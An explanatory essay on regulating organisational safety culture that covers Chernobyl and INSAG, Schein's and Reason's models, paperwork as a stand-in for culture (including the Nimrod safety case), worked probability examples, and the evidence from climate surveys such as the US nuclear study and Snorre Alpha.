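# Can Safety Culture Be Regulated? Telling an Organisation's Safety Culture from the Documents That Signal It

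## What safety culture means and what a regulator would need from it

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that shape how people in an organisation deal with risk. It matters most when no written rule applies, or when following the rules would delay work or cost money. Suppose a maintenance crew finds a fault an hour before a plant is due to restart, and no procedure covers it. Whether anyone speaks up depends partly on training and equipment, and partly on what people there take for granted about such situations. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation, oil and gas, rail and now artificial intelligence ask companies for a good safety culture, but the easiest thing for them to check is paperwork.

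### The origin of the term

The term "safety culture" came into wide use after the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986, when a test at the nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine destroyed the Unit 4 reactor. That August, Soviet scientists presented their account at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used the term in its report on the meeting but did not define it. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

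The group meant this to cover both structure and attitude. Managers set up a framework of policies, duties, training and rewards, and staff respond to it well or badly. The members thought good practices were not enough if people applied them mechanically. They also expected everyone in the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already", so they added a long appendix of questions for organisations to ask themselves. A company can answer some of these, such as whether it has issued a safety policy statement, by producing a document. Others are harder to answer, such as whether anyone can name a case where attitude to safety decided a promotion.

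The group revisited the accident in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The Soviet account of 1986 had put nearly all the blame on the operators. The group still called some of their actions ill judged, but shifted the emphasis towards the reactor's design and the way the state regulated it. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. Running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts, for instance, was not banned.

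The control rods are a more telling example. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant found that inserting the rods from the fully withdrawn position, which was meant to shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its reactivity. The chief engineering organisation told the other plants that it intended to restrict full withdrawal, but it never did, and people apparently forgot the matter. The IAEA group concluded that safety culture had been deficient throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory bodies. Soviet regulations apparently already included much of what the group called for, but nobody enforced them.

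### Layers and components

Much of the later writing on safety takes its picture of culture from Edgar Schein, who taught at MIT's business school. Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divided a group's culture into three layers. Artefacts are on the surface and include whatever a visitor can see or hear, such as the building, the organisation chart, the formal procedures and the way people behave. Stated values lie beneath them and are the principles that members give as their reasons. Underlying assumptions are the deepest layer, made up of beliefs that have worked so often that nobody in the group thinks to question them. Schein describes a manager who answers falling sales with more advertising. This is only her opinion at first, but if sales recover repeatedly, the group gradually forgets that anyone ever doubted it.

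Schein warns that artefacts are easy to observe but hard to decipher, and for an outsider this warning matters more than the scheme itself. He points out that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but for different purposes that nobody could work out from the shape. He also counts a company's published list of values as an artefact.

A workshop might have a poster by the door that reads "Anyone may stop the job". The poster is an artefact. The managers say they mean it, perhaps sincerely, and that is a stated value. Then a technician halts a job because a pressure reading looks wrong, her shift misses its target, and she loses her monthly bonus. The lost bonus is also an artefact, since an observer can see it, but it doesn't fit with the poster or with what the managers said. Perhaps everyone in the building takes it for granted that output comes first, and that people may stop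 the job so long as they bear the cost. Or perhaps the bonus formula is ten years old and nobody thought about it. An observer can't tell which from one incident. It would help to know whether the managers were embarrassed and paid her, or whether they and her colleagues found the deduction unremarkable. Either way, the other technicians saw what happened, and one of them may ignore the next reading that looks wrong.

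The example is plausible. INSAG's members wrote in 1991 that incentives at a nuclear plant should not depend on production alone. Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, a paper for an IAEA meeting, noted that most American organisations praise teamwork but pay individuals. When their members are asked why, he wrote, they reveal an assumption that only individuals can really answer for results. He also described a consultant who asks groups of workers which rules matter, when it is all right to break them, and why. In one New York case, workers had left off their safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the lenses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing, though a record of the violation alone would have suggested carelessness.

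In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason named five components that an organisation would have to build. The aim is an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know the current state of everything its safety depends on. Reason more or less equates this with safety culture itself. It needs a reporting culture, because where accidents are rare, most of the evidence comes from people who report their own errors and near misses. They won't report them if they expect punishment, so the organisation also needs a just culture, in which people can report honest errors without penalty, reckless acts still bring sanctions, and everyone knows how the two are distinguished. In a flexible culture, authority moves in a crisis to whoever understands the problem. Researchers aboard a US aircraft carrier saw senior non-commissioned officers guide their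 superiors when the pace of flying rose, and the normal hierarchy return when it fell. A learning culture draws the right conclusions and acts on them, though organisations tend to put off acting.

Reason attributed most of the difference in safety between airlines to safety culture. In 1995 the risk to passengers differed by a factor of 42 between the world's safest and least safe airlines, although they flew much the same aircraft with similarly trained crews. His explanation is an inference, since he offers no measure of any airline's culture to compare with its accident record, and he grants that national and company resources play some part. He also warned that an organisation can have all five components of a safety culture without making them work together, just as it can have all the parts of a machine without making it work.

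### Climate, management systems and injury rates

People often use "safety culture" for things that are easier to assess. The closest of these is safety climate, which is what staff say they perceive about safety at a given time. Dov Zohar's 1980 definition, which Griffin and Curcuruto quote in a review of the field, refers to the unified picture that workers hold of safety in their organisation. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) explain that researchers study culture through observation and interviews, and climate with a questionnaire. In the workshop, a survey the month after the technician lost her bonus might well show fewer people agreeing that managers support those who stop a job. That would be a change in climate, whereas the assumption about output is part of the culture and could have been there for twenty years.

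Usage is still loose. The OECD's *Fostering a safety culture in the energy sector* treats employee surveys as a common way of measuring culture, whereas Schein would call the climate that such a survey records another artefact.

A safety management system (SMS), as distinct from safety culture, is the set of formal policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation finds, assesses and controls hazards. The workshop's SMS might include a stop-work procedure, a form, and a named manager who reviews each stoppage. All of these could have been in order on the day the technician lost her money. A regulator can accept an SMS while staff describe the organisation rather differently, as happened at Boeing.

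Many companies quote their injury rate as proof that they are safe. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, cuts and other harm to individual workers, while process safety means preventing rare disasters such as explosions and large leaks. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The Canada Energy Regulator's review of major accidents, *A Regulatory Priority for Safety Culture*, lists BP's reliance on a low personal injury rate as a sign of safety among the contributing factors, along with rewards that favoured personal safety figures over the control of the refinery's major hazards.

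The two kinds of accident have largely different causes. Handrails, gloves and careful lifting reduce the injury rate, but they don't stop a corroded pipe from bursting. Regulators can't rely on counting disasters instead, because there are too few. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 100 chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The first plant is ten times as dangerous, but it will still get through ten years without an explosion about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), compared with about 99% for the second. Ten years without an explosion therefore hardly helps a regulator tell them apart. Regulators became interested in culture in large part because they wanted a warning before an explosion.

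### What a regulator would need

How much a regulator needs to know about culture depends on the kind of rule it enforces. Prescriptive regulation requires specific acts or equipment, such as an emergency stop button within two metres of every workstation, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. Goal-based regulation states an outcome and leaves the means to the company. It might require, for example, that workers can halt unsafe work without suffering for it. To check that, someone has to ask a technician who stopped work whether it affected her bonus. Management-based regulation requires a company to plan and run its own system for controlling risk. A workshop would have to write a stop-work procedure, train people in it, log each stoppage and review the log, and the inspector would mostly read the resulting documents.

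Prescriptive rules are the simplest to enforce, but the OECD team observes that they often fail because nobody can list in advance every way safety might break down. Less prescriptive systems rely on workers being alert to risk, so they depend on safety culture. Norway's offshore rules go furthest by making a sound safety culture a legal duty in its own right.

Whether such a duty can work depends on whether anyone can define culture well enough for a firm to know its duty, whether a regulator can observe that culture well enough to judge it, and whether legal pressure can change it. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee meeting the others.

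Safety culture has no internationally agreed definition, and the differences between the definitions in use matter for the law. The Canada Energy Regulator defines it as the attitudes, values, norms and beliefs that a group shares about risk and safety. By that definition even a reckless firm has a safety culture, though a bad one, so a legal duty to have one would require nothing. Under INSAG's definition only good organisations have one, but a firm must then work out how much attention each issue's significance warrants. Reason called INSAG's definition a "motherhood" statement, an ideal without the means of reaching it. In *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, Guldenmund (2010) attributes the problem to combining the two words, because scholars try to study culture without passing judgement, but nobody is neutral about safety.

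The assumptions in Schein's bottom layer are hard to observe. Guldenmund argues that if they are hidden even from the people who hold them, asking about them directly is no use. The researcher has to infer them, predict where they should show up, and look there. He also asks whether a second researcher would reach the same account of the same firm, and leaves the question open. Scholars can tolerate that doubt, but a company fined on the strength of one inspector's reading would probably raise it on appeal.

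An organisation may not have a single safety culture. Executives, engineers and operators tend to hold different assumptions about safety, and senior executives consistently rate their organisation's safety culture higher than front-line staff do, according to research reviewed in *Safety Culture*, a chapter of the US National Academies' 2016 study of offshore oil and gas. Still, a regulator may not need to uncover these underlying assumptions. It can notice that a bonus scheme contradicts a safety poster without knowing what anyone assumes, and that contradiction is reason enough to start asking questions.

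The National Academies committee saw culture as something an organisation is, and as hard to change deliberately. Reason sided with the managers who treat it as something an organisation has. He accepted that nobody can change adults' values by design, but practices can change, and he thought that doing things differently leads in time to thinking differently. Part of his best evidence is a US rule under which pilots who break an aviation regulation by mistake and report it to NASA within ten days escape a fine or suspension, with exceptions for accidents, crimes and recent offenders. Reports rose from about 400 a month early on to more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s. The increase does not prove that flying became safer, but the promise not to punish does seem to have helped make reporting a habit. The aviation authority could make that promise because it controlled the punishment. It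 is less clear what a regulator can do about bonuses that a company's own managers decide, and a firm under pressure to improve its culture may find it cheaper to print a new poster than to change how it pays people.

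## How documents come to stand in for safety culture

Suppose a new law requires the workshop with the stop-work poster to let its technicians halt unsafe work without penalty. The managers have no objection, but they don't know what would satisfy an inspector, so they hire a consultant. She sells them a stop-work policy, a form, some training slides and a log for recording stoppages. A year later an auditor finds the policy signed, the training register complete and three stoppages in the log, and he certifies that the workshop complies. The bonus formula has not changed, so a technician who halts a job still loses money. Nobody has lied to the auditor, and the managers may well believe they have solved the problem.

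The auditor relied on paper evidence, meaning the policies, manuals, training records and published commitments that an organisation offers as proof of how it treats safety. If the arrangements in the workshop's file differ from those on the shop floor for years, sociologists would call it decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal structures and the work people do.

### From a broad duty to a certificate

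Documents can come to stand in for safety culture because the duty is so broad. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. Compliance was symbolic where these measures showed respect for the law but did little to change who got hired or promoted. Some of the new offices pushed for change. But Edelman also found that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to decide what the law meant. "Safety culture" is vaguer than "discrimination", so a regulator that requires it probably runs a greater risk of letting companies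 define the duty. If every company responds with a policy and an annual survey, inspectors may come to think that this is what the duty requires.

In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why organisations adopt structures that do little for the work. Outsiders expect a properly run organisation to have certain departments, procedures and job titles. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, and with it money and customers, whether or not it works any better. Meyer and Rowan called such structures ceremonial. These structures often fit the work badly, so managers keep them separate from it. Everyone avoids looking too closely and trusts in everyone else's good faith, as in the workshop, where neither the auditor nor the managers bring up pay.

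In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, examined the auditor's role. Auditors can rarely watch the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. They can do this only if the system leaves records, and organisations therefore put effort into becoming auditable. Some set up a unit to deal with auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, the audit changes the work by pushing people towards whatever gets recorded, which may be worse than no change.

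Paperwork can also reassure the people who write it. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans to deal with disasters that nobody knew how to control, such as a huge oil spill at sea. The planners had little relevant experience, so they treated the disaster as a larger version of something familiar. The plans were of little use as instructions, but they helped persuade the public, and often the planners themselves, that the organisation could control the danger.

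A more ordinary version of this happens on building sites. A contract may forbid work from starting until someone has written a risk assessment. Once it is written, work can start, and people tend to believe they have dealt with the risk because they have a document about it. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) call such a document an "enabling device" in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*. Their paper is theoretical, so it explains how a written plan could make work more dangerous but not how often that happens.

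### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) define safety work as whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments, running inductions and compiling injury statistics. They define the safety of work as the prevention of injury. Organisations offer evidence of safety work because it is extremely hard to demonstrate that the work itself is safe. Rae and Provan argue that safety work has a purpose even when it prevents no injuries, because without it an organisation could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and could not go on with its main business.

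In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) said that regulators rely on a long chain of causes. Rules give inspectors something to ask for, and companies do work to satisfy the inspectors. That work is supposed to produce a functioning management system, which is supposed to change equipment and procedures until the job is safer. Any of these links can fail. For example, some companies require workers to pause before a job, look for hazards and write down the result, an exercise called a Take 5. Provan described an apprentice who sits in the truck filling in the form while the rest of the crew set up, then collects everyone's initials.

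One inspector doubted that such paperwork did any harm. Rae replied that it takes up time people would otherwise spend on safety. He had seen supervisors go from spending all their time with their crews to spending half the day preparing paperwork for the next day. Workers also learn that much of the paperwork exists to protect the company, and they become cynical about the parts that matter. He thought regulators in aerospace and nuclear power had already made this mistake by demanding culture programmes and assessments. In his view, a company that surveys its staff to appease a regulator is showing the opposite of a safety culture.

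These are anecdotes, but some systematic evidence supports them. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administration, on demonstrating safety and on social tasks, and often could not say what a task was for. Carl Horsley, an intensive-care doctor, reported in HindSight (2017), an aviation safety magazine, that his own organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines. Of these, 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, including by the people who wrote them.

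### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry into the wider causes and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot duct in a compartment low in the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. Engineers had created the danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

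The best chance to notice came with a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. New regulations in September 2002 required one for every military aircraft, but work on the Nimrod's had begun in 2001. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

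According to the review's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Later the project team had to settle the outstanding risks itself, and it rated H73 as "tolerable". In November 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have served as a warning.

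He attributed much of this to the assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who are sure of the conclusion have little reason to read the argument, so the safety case became a form to complete. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, flew and maintained the Nimrods, but hardly any of them knew that the safety case existed.

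Haddon-Cave was certain that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Inquiries often reach such conclusions in hindsight, knowing which of many hazards mattered. His is stronger than most because H73 was already on the list and somebody only had to follow it up. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

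The review also criticised the ministry, which was reorganising and cutting costs by a fifth, for a safety culture that put "business" ahead of airworthiness. But the safety case was about a machine, and an engineer could have checked it by opening the compartment and looking at the hot duct. People still signed off the duct on the strength of reports they had not read. A regulator should be even more wary of a file about an organisation's attitudes, which nobody can inspect directly.

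### What auditors miss

According to Haddon-Cave, auditors of military safety cases tended to look at the process and not the substance. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard a similar complaint from Major Holden, a former railway inspector, who said that audits "tended to chase paper trails". Auditors checked whether a company was following its safety case, he said, but seldom asked whether the safety case was sound.

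Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 major accident reports for passages in which investigators described what an audit could have done but didn't. They sorted these into nine kinds of failure in four groups. In the first group, auditors misjudged how serious a threat was. In the second, they knew of a problem but did not respond properly as it got worse. The third involved confusion over the purpose and scope of an audit. The fourth, failures of attention, is the most relevant to culture. Auditors concentrated on paperwork at the expense of operations or critical hazards, or they "failed silently", missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

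An audit that fails silently does more damage than having no audit, because it reassures managers who might otherwise have worried. The study can't show how common such failures are, because accident reports cover organisations where things went wrong, not those where an auditor prevented an accident. Investigators also know the outcome when they judge what an auditor should have seen. Much of the recent criticism of safety paperwork comes from a few researchers around Griffith University in Australia, so these papers are not entirely independent evidence.

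### When a document carries information

Some documents can still be good evidence of safety culture. The economist Michael Spence explained the general principle in 1973, using the job market as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. They can infer ability from the degree only if less able people find it harder to get. If everyone found it equally easy, everyone would have one and employers would learn nothing from it. In the same way, a document is good evidence of a strong safety culture only if an organisation with a weak one would find it harder to produce.

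A regulator learns little from a firm's safety policy if firms with weak safety cultures publish one almost as often as firms with strong ones. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 firms have strong safety cultures and 600 have weak ones, and that 98% of the strong firms and 90% of the weak ones publish a policy. That makes 392 strong firms and 540 weak firms with a policy, or 932 altogether. A regulator who picks one of these 932 at random has a 42% chance of picking a firm with a strong culture, compared with 40% if she picks from all 1,000.

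Now suppose 80% of strong firms and only 20% of weak ones show another sign, such as a run of cases in which someone stopped a job, the firm missed a delivery, and the person who stopped it still got the full bonus. Then 320 strong firms and 120 weak ones show the sign, and the estimate rises to 320 in 440, or 73%. A weak firm can't easily produce this sign because it would have to give up the output and pay the bonus, and a firm that did so regularly would be turning into a strong one. The regulator would probably learn about these cases from production logs and payroll records, which are also documents but are better evidence than the policy because they are expensive to fake.

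A large set of documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms tend to buy such documents as a set. If the regulator had ten documents, each as weak as the policy, and firms produced each one independently, all ten would raise her estimate to about 61%. But if a firm with one almost always has the other nine, the full set raises her estimate only to roughly 42%, about the same as the policy alone. The same applies to AI developers' safety frameworks once nearly all developers publish one.

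A good sign can also become less reliable once firms know the regulator is looking for it. Suppose she announces that she will look for stoppages where the bonus was still paid, and weak firms respond by staging a few cheap ones. If the share of weak firms showing the sign rises from 20% to 60%, the probability that a firm showing it has a strong safety culture falls from 73% to 47%.

Regulators should avoid becoming more confident than the evidence allows. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2016) uses the term "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity provides unwarranted assurance. A regulator whose confidence in an organisation's safety culture rises from 40% to 80% after seeing its policy has made this mistake, even if the policy is excellent and entirely true.

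### The case for paperwork

The same figures are a reason to keep asking for policies. Only 8 of the 400 strong firms have no policy, compared with 60 of the 600 weak ones. If a firm has none, the chance that its culture is strong drops from 40% to 8 in 68, or about 12%. Lacking a policy is therefore much more informative than having one. Checking for a policy will identify only a tenth of the weak firms, but it takes very little effort.

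Another, broader defence is that culture depends on formal structure. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, makes this case in *Culture follows structure*. It argues that staff who keep quiet about mistakes are adapting sensibly to the system they work in, and that the remedy is a better system, with risk controls and named people at the top who answer for them. HSSIB credits the large reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail to safety management systems that regulators made compulsory. That probably gives the systems too much credit, since these industries also got much better equipment. But the point about responsibility is a good one, because if no document names the manager who reviews stoppages, everyone in the workshop can say it was somebody else's job.

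Documents also preserve information. Separate guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence gives this as one reason to value safety cases, which keep important safety information in a form that people can trace later. The Nimrod paperwork, for example, included the fire hazard, and the review blamed the project team for not reading it carefully, which suggests that a careful reader would have learned something. Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted the ministry to keep them but make them shorter, write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

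The new name does not seem to have caught on, but other parts of his advice have. The UK Ministry of Defence's current manual for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, requires consultation with operators and maintainers and deliberately offers no template. It also calls for evidence that includes "verbs as well as nouns". For instance, a pilot's logbook can support a claim that the pilot has flown enough recently, but only if someone keeps it up to date. So the safety case also needs evidence that supervisors check the logbooks every month. But a supervisor could record a check without looking at the logbook, so this evidence can be unreliable too.

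Provan and Rae suggested that if a worker on site can explain the risks of the job, an inspector could accept that in place of a written risk assessment. They thought inspectors should still enforce well-proven precautions against serious dangers, such as wearing a harness at height or shoring up a deep trench. A conversation is harder to fake than a form, at least if the inspector picks the worker. But unless someone records it, the next inspector or a court will have nothing to compare later accounts with.

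Other people can test a written claim. Reviewers of Boeing could compare its manuals with what its employees told them. In the workshop, the log of three stoppages was poor evidence that technicians could halt a job without losing pay, and the auditor was wrong to treat it as proof. But the log recorded the dates and who had stopped the work, so he could have asked to see the three corresponding payslips.

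## What staff questionnaires measure and what they miss

The auditor could also have asked the workshop's technicians whether they expected to lose money for halting a job. That is easy in one workshop, but a regulator responsible for hundreds of sites can't talk to everyone, so the usual substitute is a questionnaire. It measures safety climate, not the assumptions underneath, but that might be enough if low scores predicted accidents.

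### How a survey turns opinions into a score

A climate survey is a list of short statements, called items, which staff rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", usually on a five- or seven-point scale. The *Survey on safety culture* from Prevent, a Swedish work-environment organisation, includes "I have enough time to work safely" and "I can point out failures in safety without risking negative consequences". Designers group the items into dimensions, such as management commitment or willingness to report. They turn the answers into numbers, reverse those for negatively worded items, and average the scores for each person and then for each site.

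Questionnaire designers disagree about which dimensions to measure. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) examined 29 questionnaires in *Safety Climate and Injuries* and found between 3 and 69 items in each. Some included items on how dangerous the job was, which reveal little about safety climate because work such as firefighting is dangerous even when it is managed well.

One of the more careful surveys, reported in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014), covered almost every nuclear power station in the United States. Morrow, Koves and Barnes started with 110 items. They used half of the responses to group items that people tended to answer alike, and the other half to check those groups. They kept 60 items in nine dimensions.

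Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of internal consistency, the extent to which answers to items meant to measure the same thing rise and fall together. In its simplest form it equals kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. The nuclear survey had an alpha of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Alpha increases with the number of items, so a high value does not necessarily mean that the items are closely correlated. An average correlation of 0.45 gives 0.98 with 60 items but only 0.71 with three. Staff who ticked "agree" all the way down the page would also produce a high alpha.

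Averages can be misleading too. Suppose the company that owns the workshop has two other workshops of the same size, and the three score 4.4, 4.3 and 2.7 out of 5. The company's average is 3.8, which looks respectable. A regulator who sees only that figure won't know that one workshop scored far below the others.

The 2.7 is also an average. Perhaps 70% of the staff there score 3 and 30% score 2, so nearly everyone has a similar, lukewarm view. Or perhaps the staff are split equally between two shifts, with everyone on days scoring 4 and those on nights scoring 1 (60%) or 2 (40%). Researchers distinguish these cases with an index of agreement, which compares the variance of the answers with the variance of random answers, which is 2 on a five-point scale. In the first case the variance is 0.21 and the index is 1 − 0.21/2, or about 0.9. In the second the variance is 1.81 and the index is about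 0.1. A site with an index that low has no shared climate to average, and someone ought to investigate why the night shift's scores are so much lower.

Researchers also check whether sites differ by more than chance would explain. The nuclear plants did, but the published figures imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual scores was between plants. The rest was between people at the same plant. The plant averages were still fairly stable, because averaging the scores of about 46 people per plant largely cancelled out individual differences.

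### How well scores track outcomes

Many studies have compared climate scores with injuries, and meta-analyses have pooled the results. *How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019) cites several of them in calling climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. Better scores fairly consistently go with fewer injuries, but the relationship is modest, and the timing of the measurements complicates it. Someone who has just seen a colleague get hurt will probably think less of the company's safety, so a study that compares this year's scores with last year's injuries may be measuring the effect of the injuries on the scores.

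Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found an average correlation of −0.22 in retrospective studies, where the injuries came before the survey, and −0.33 in prospective ones, where they came afterwards. Beus and colleagues looked separately at the climate shared by a group or site and found the opposite pattern, with a stronger correlation for earlier injuries (−0.29) than for later ones (−0.24). *Workplace Safety*, by Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), reported a stronger correlation for group climate, −0.39 across six studies, but did not separate retrospective from prospective studies.

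A correlation of −0.24 means that climate scores account for about 6% of the variation in later injuries (0.24²). If scores and injury rates are roughly normally distributed, a site in the lower-scoring half has about a 58% chance of being in the half with more injuries, against 50% for a site picked at random. The correlation seems to vary a lot between settings. Beus and colleagues estimated a range from −0.65, which would be very useful to a regulator, to +0.18, which would mean that sites with higher scores tended to have more injuries. The correlation was weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period, as one would expect if climate changes over time.

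Injury records are unreliable. A US government audit suggested that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. A company that punishes people for reporting might therefore have a poor safety climate and an excellent injury record, which would make the correlation between climate and injuries look weaker than it is.

A regulator of hazardous plants cares more about explosions and leaks than about cuts and falls, but there is less evidence on explosions and leaks. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compared 28 offshore installations belonging to one company and found that those with worse safety climate scores had more oil or gas leaks over the following 12 months. Payne's *Leading and lagging* (2010) used a survey of 7,728 employees at 62 chemical and manufacturing sites. Perceptions of good routine housekeeping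 were related to incidents that harmed the environment in the year before the survey and the year after.

The nuclear study has the widest range of outcomes. In summer 2010 the researchers invited 6,333 people at 63 sites to take part, and 48% replied, leaving 2,876 usable responses. They compared each site's average with 11 performance measures kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. An asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

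| Measure of performance | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings linked to human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings linked to identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses of concern to the NRC | −0.23 | −0.26* |
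| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

If the survey scores were unrelated to these measures, about one of the 22 correlations would pass the test by chance. Thirteen did, so the scores evidently reflect something about how a plant is run. But only three measures passed in both years, and the accident rate, the most familiar measure of safety, passed in neither. Some of the others are not independent checks on culture, because inspectors had decided which findings to attribute to wider weaknesses, and staff may have rated their plant lower because they knew it had done badly in inspections.

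Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that they surveyed each plant only once, so they can't show that a better safety culture causes better performance, and that they don't know whether their results hold in other industries. They also warn that nobody has established a score that separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one. A regulator would need such a threshold before penalising a company for its score.

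Questions that asked staff about themselves worked worst. Nearly everyone considers themselves responsible, so items such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" averaged 6.54 out of 7, and scores on them had little relation to most measures of performance. The dimension called questioning attitude, which includes whether staff promptly report conditions that could affect safety, worked much better. Plants that scored low on it had more allegations in both years, perhaps because people who doubt that their managers will act go to the regulator.

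### Too few disasters to test against

The nuclear study's outcomes included no disasters, because none occurred. Suppose sites with a good safety culture have one major accident per 1,000 site-years, and a poor culture doubles the risk. Over 1,000 site-years in each group, the expected number of accidents is one at high-scoring sites and two at low-scoring sites. If accidents happen independently, there is only about a 61% chance that the low-scoring group will have more of them. There is a 21% chance of a tie and an 18% chance that the high-scoring group will have more.

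She would need roughly 23,000 site-years in each group, and about 70 accidents in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubled risk at the usual level of significance. Collecting that much data from the 63 American nuclear sites would take more than 700 years.

So researchers use more frequent events, such as injuries, leaks and emergency shutdowns, and hope that disasters follow the same pattern. That seems reasonable for leaks and shutdowns, since either can be an early step towards a disaster, but doubtful for injuries, given how good BP's injury rate looked before the Texas City explosion. An alternative is to check what staff had said on a survey at a place where a disaster later nearly happened.

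### The survey before the Snorre Alpha blowout

Stian Antonsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, did this for Snorre Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Its staff had taken part in a safety culture survey in 2003. On 28 November 2004 the operator, Statoil, lost control of a well, and gas came up through the seabed and surrounded the platform but did not ignite. Most of the crew left by helicopter, while about 35 people stayed aboard and eventually stopped the flow.

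Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, draw partly on the official investigations to describe the preparations. Statoil wanted to close off an old well and drill a new one from the same opening. The old well had holes in its steel casing, which an earlier operator had covered with an inner pipe, and the crew would have to pull out part of that pipe. On 2 November planners changed the order of the work so the crew would open the well to the high-pressure reservoir before removing the pipe. The planners did not think through what would happen when both the pipe and the barrier below it were gone.

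A separate meeting to discuss the risks was postponed to 19 November. The rig finished its previous job two days early, so work on the well began that same day and the meeting was cancelled. The unit's leaders had made "delivery on production" the standard for everything else, and critical remarks about control of the well were suppressed.

Antonsen compared the 2003 survey results with two investigations done after the blowout. The survey had given a favourable picture of safety on the platform, but the investigators found serious weaknesses in how people followed procedures, assessed risks and managed the work, none of which the survey had detected. He doubted that such surveys could predict major accidents.

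There are other ways to explain the mismatch. The investigators had the benefit of hindsight. Conditions may also have worsened after the survey. Statoil took over from Norsk Hydro in 2003, the platform's second change of operator in about four years, and a new drilling contractor followed. A survey of the platform would also have mainly recorded the views of people offshore, although the onshore unit did much of the planning. The crew may have been right to think well of one another, since Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit their skill and mutual trust with saving the platform. But even if all this is true, a regulator who relied on the survey would have been reassured about a platform that was about a year from disaster.

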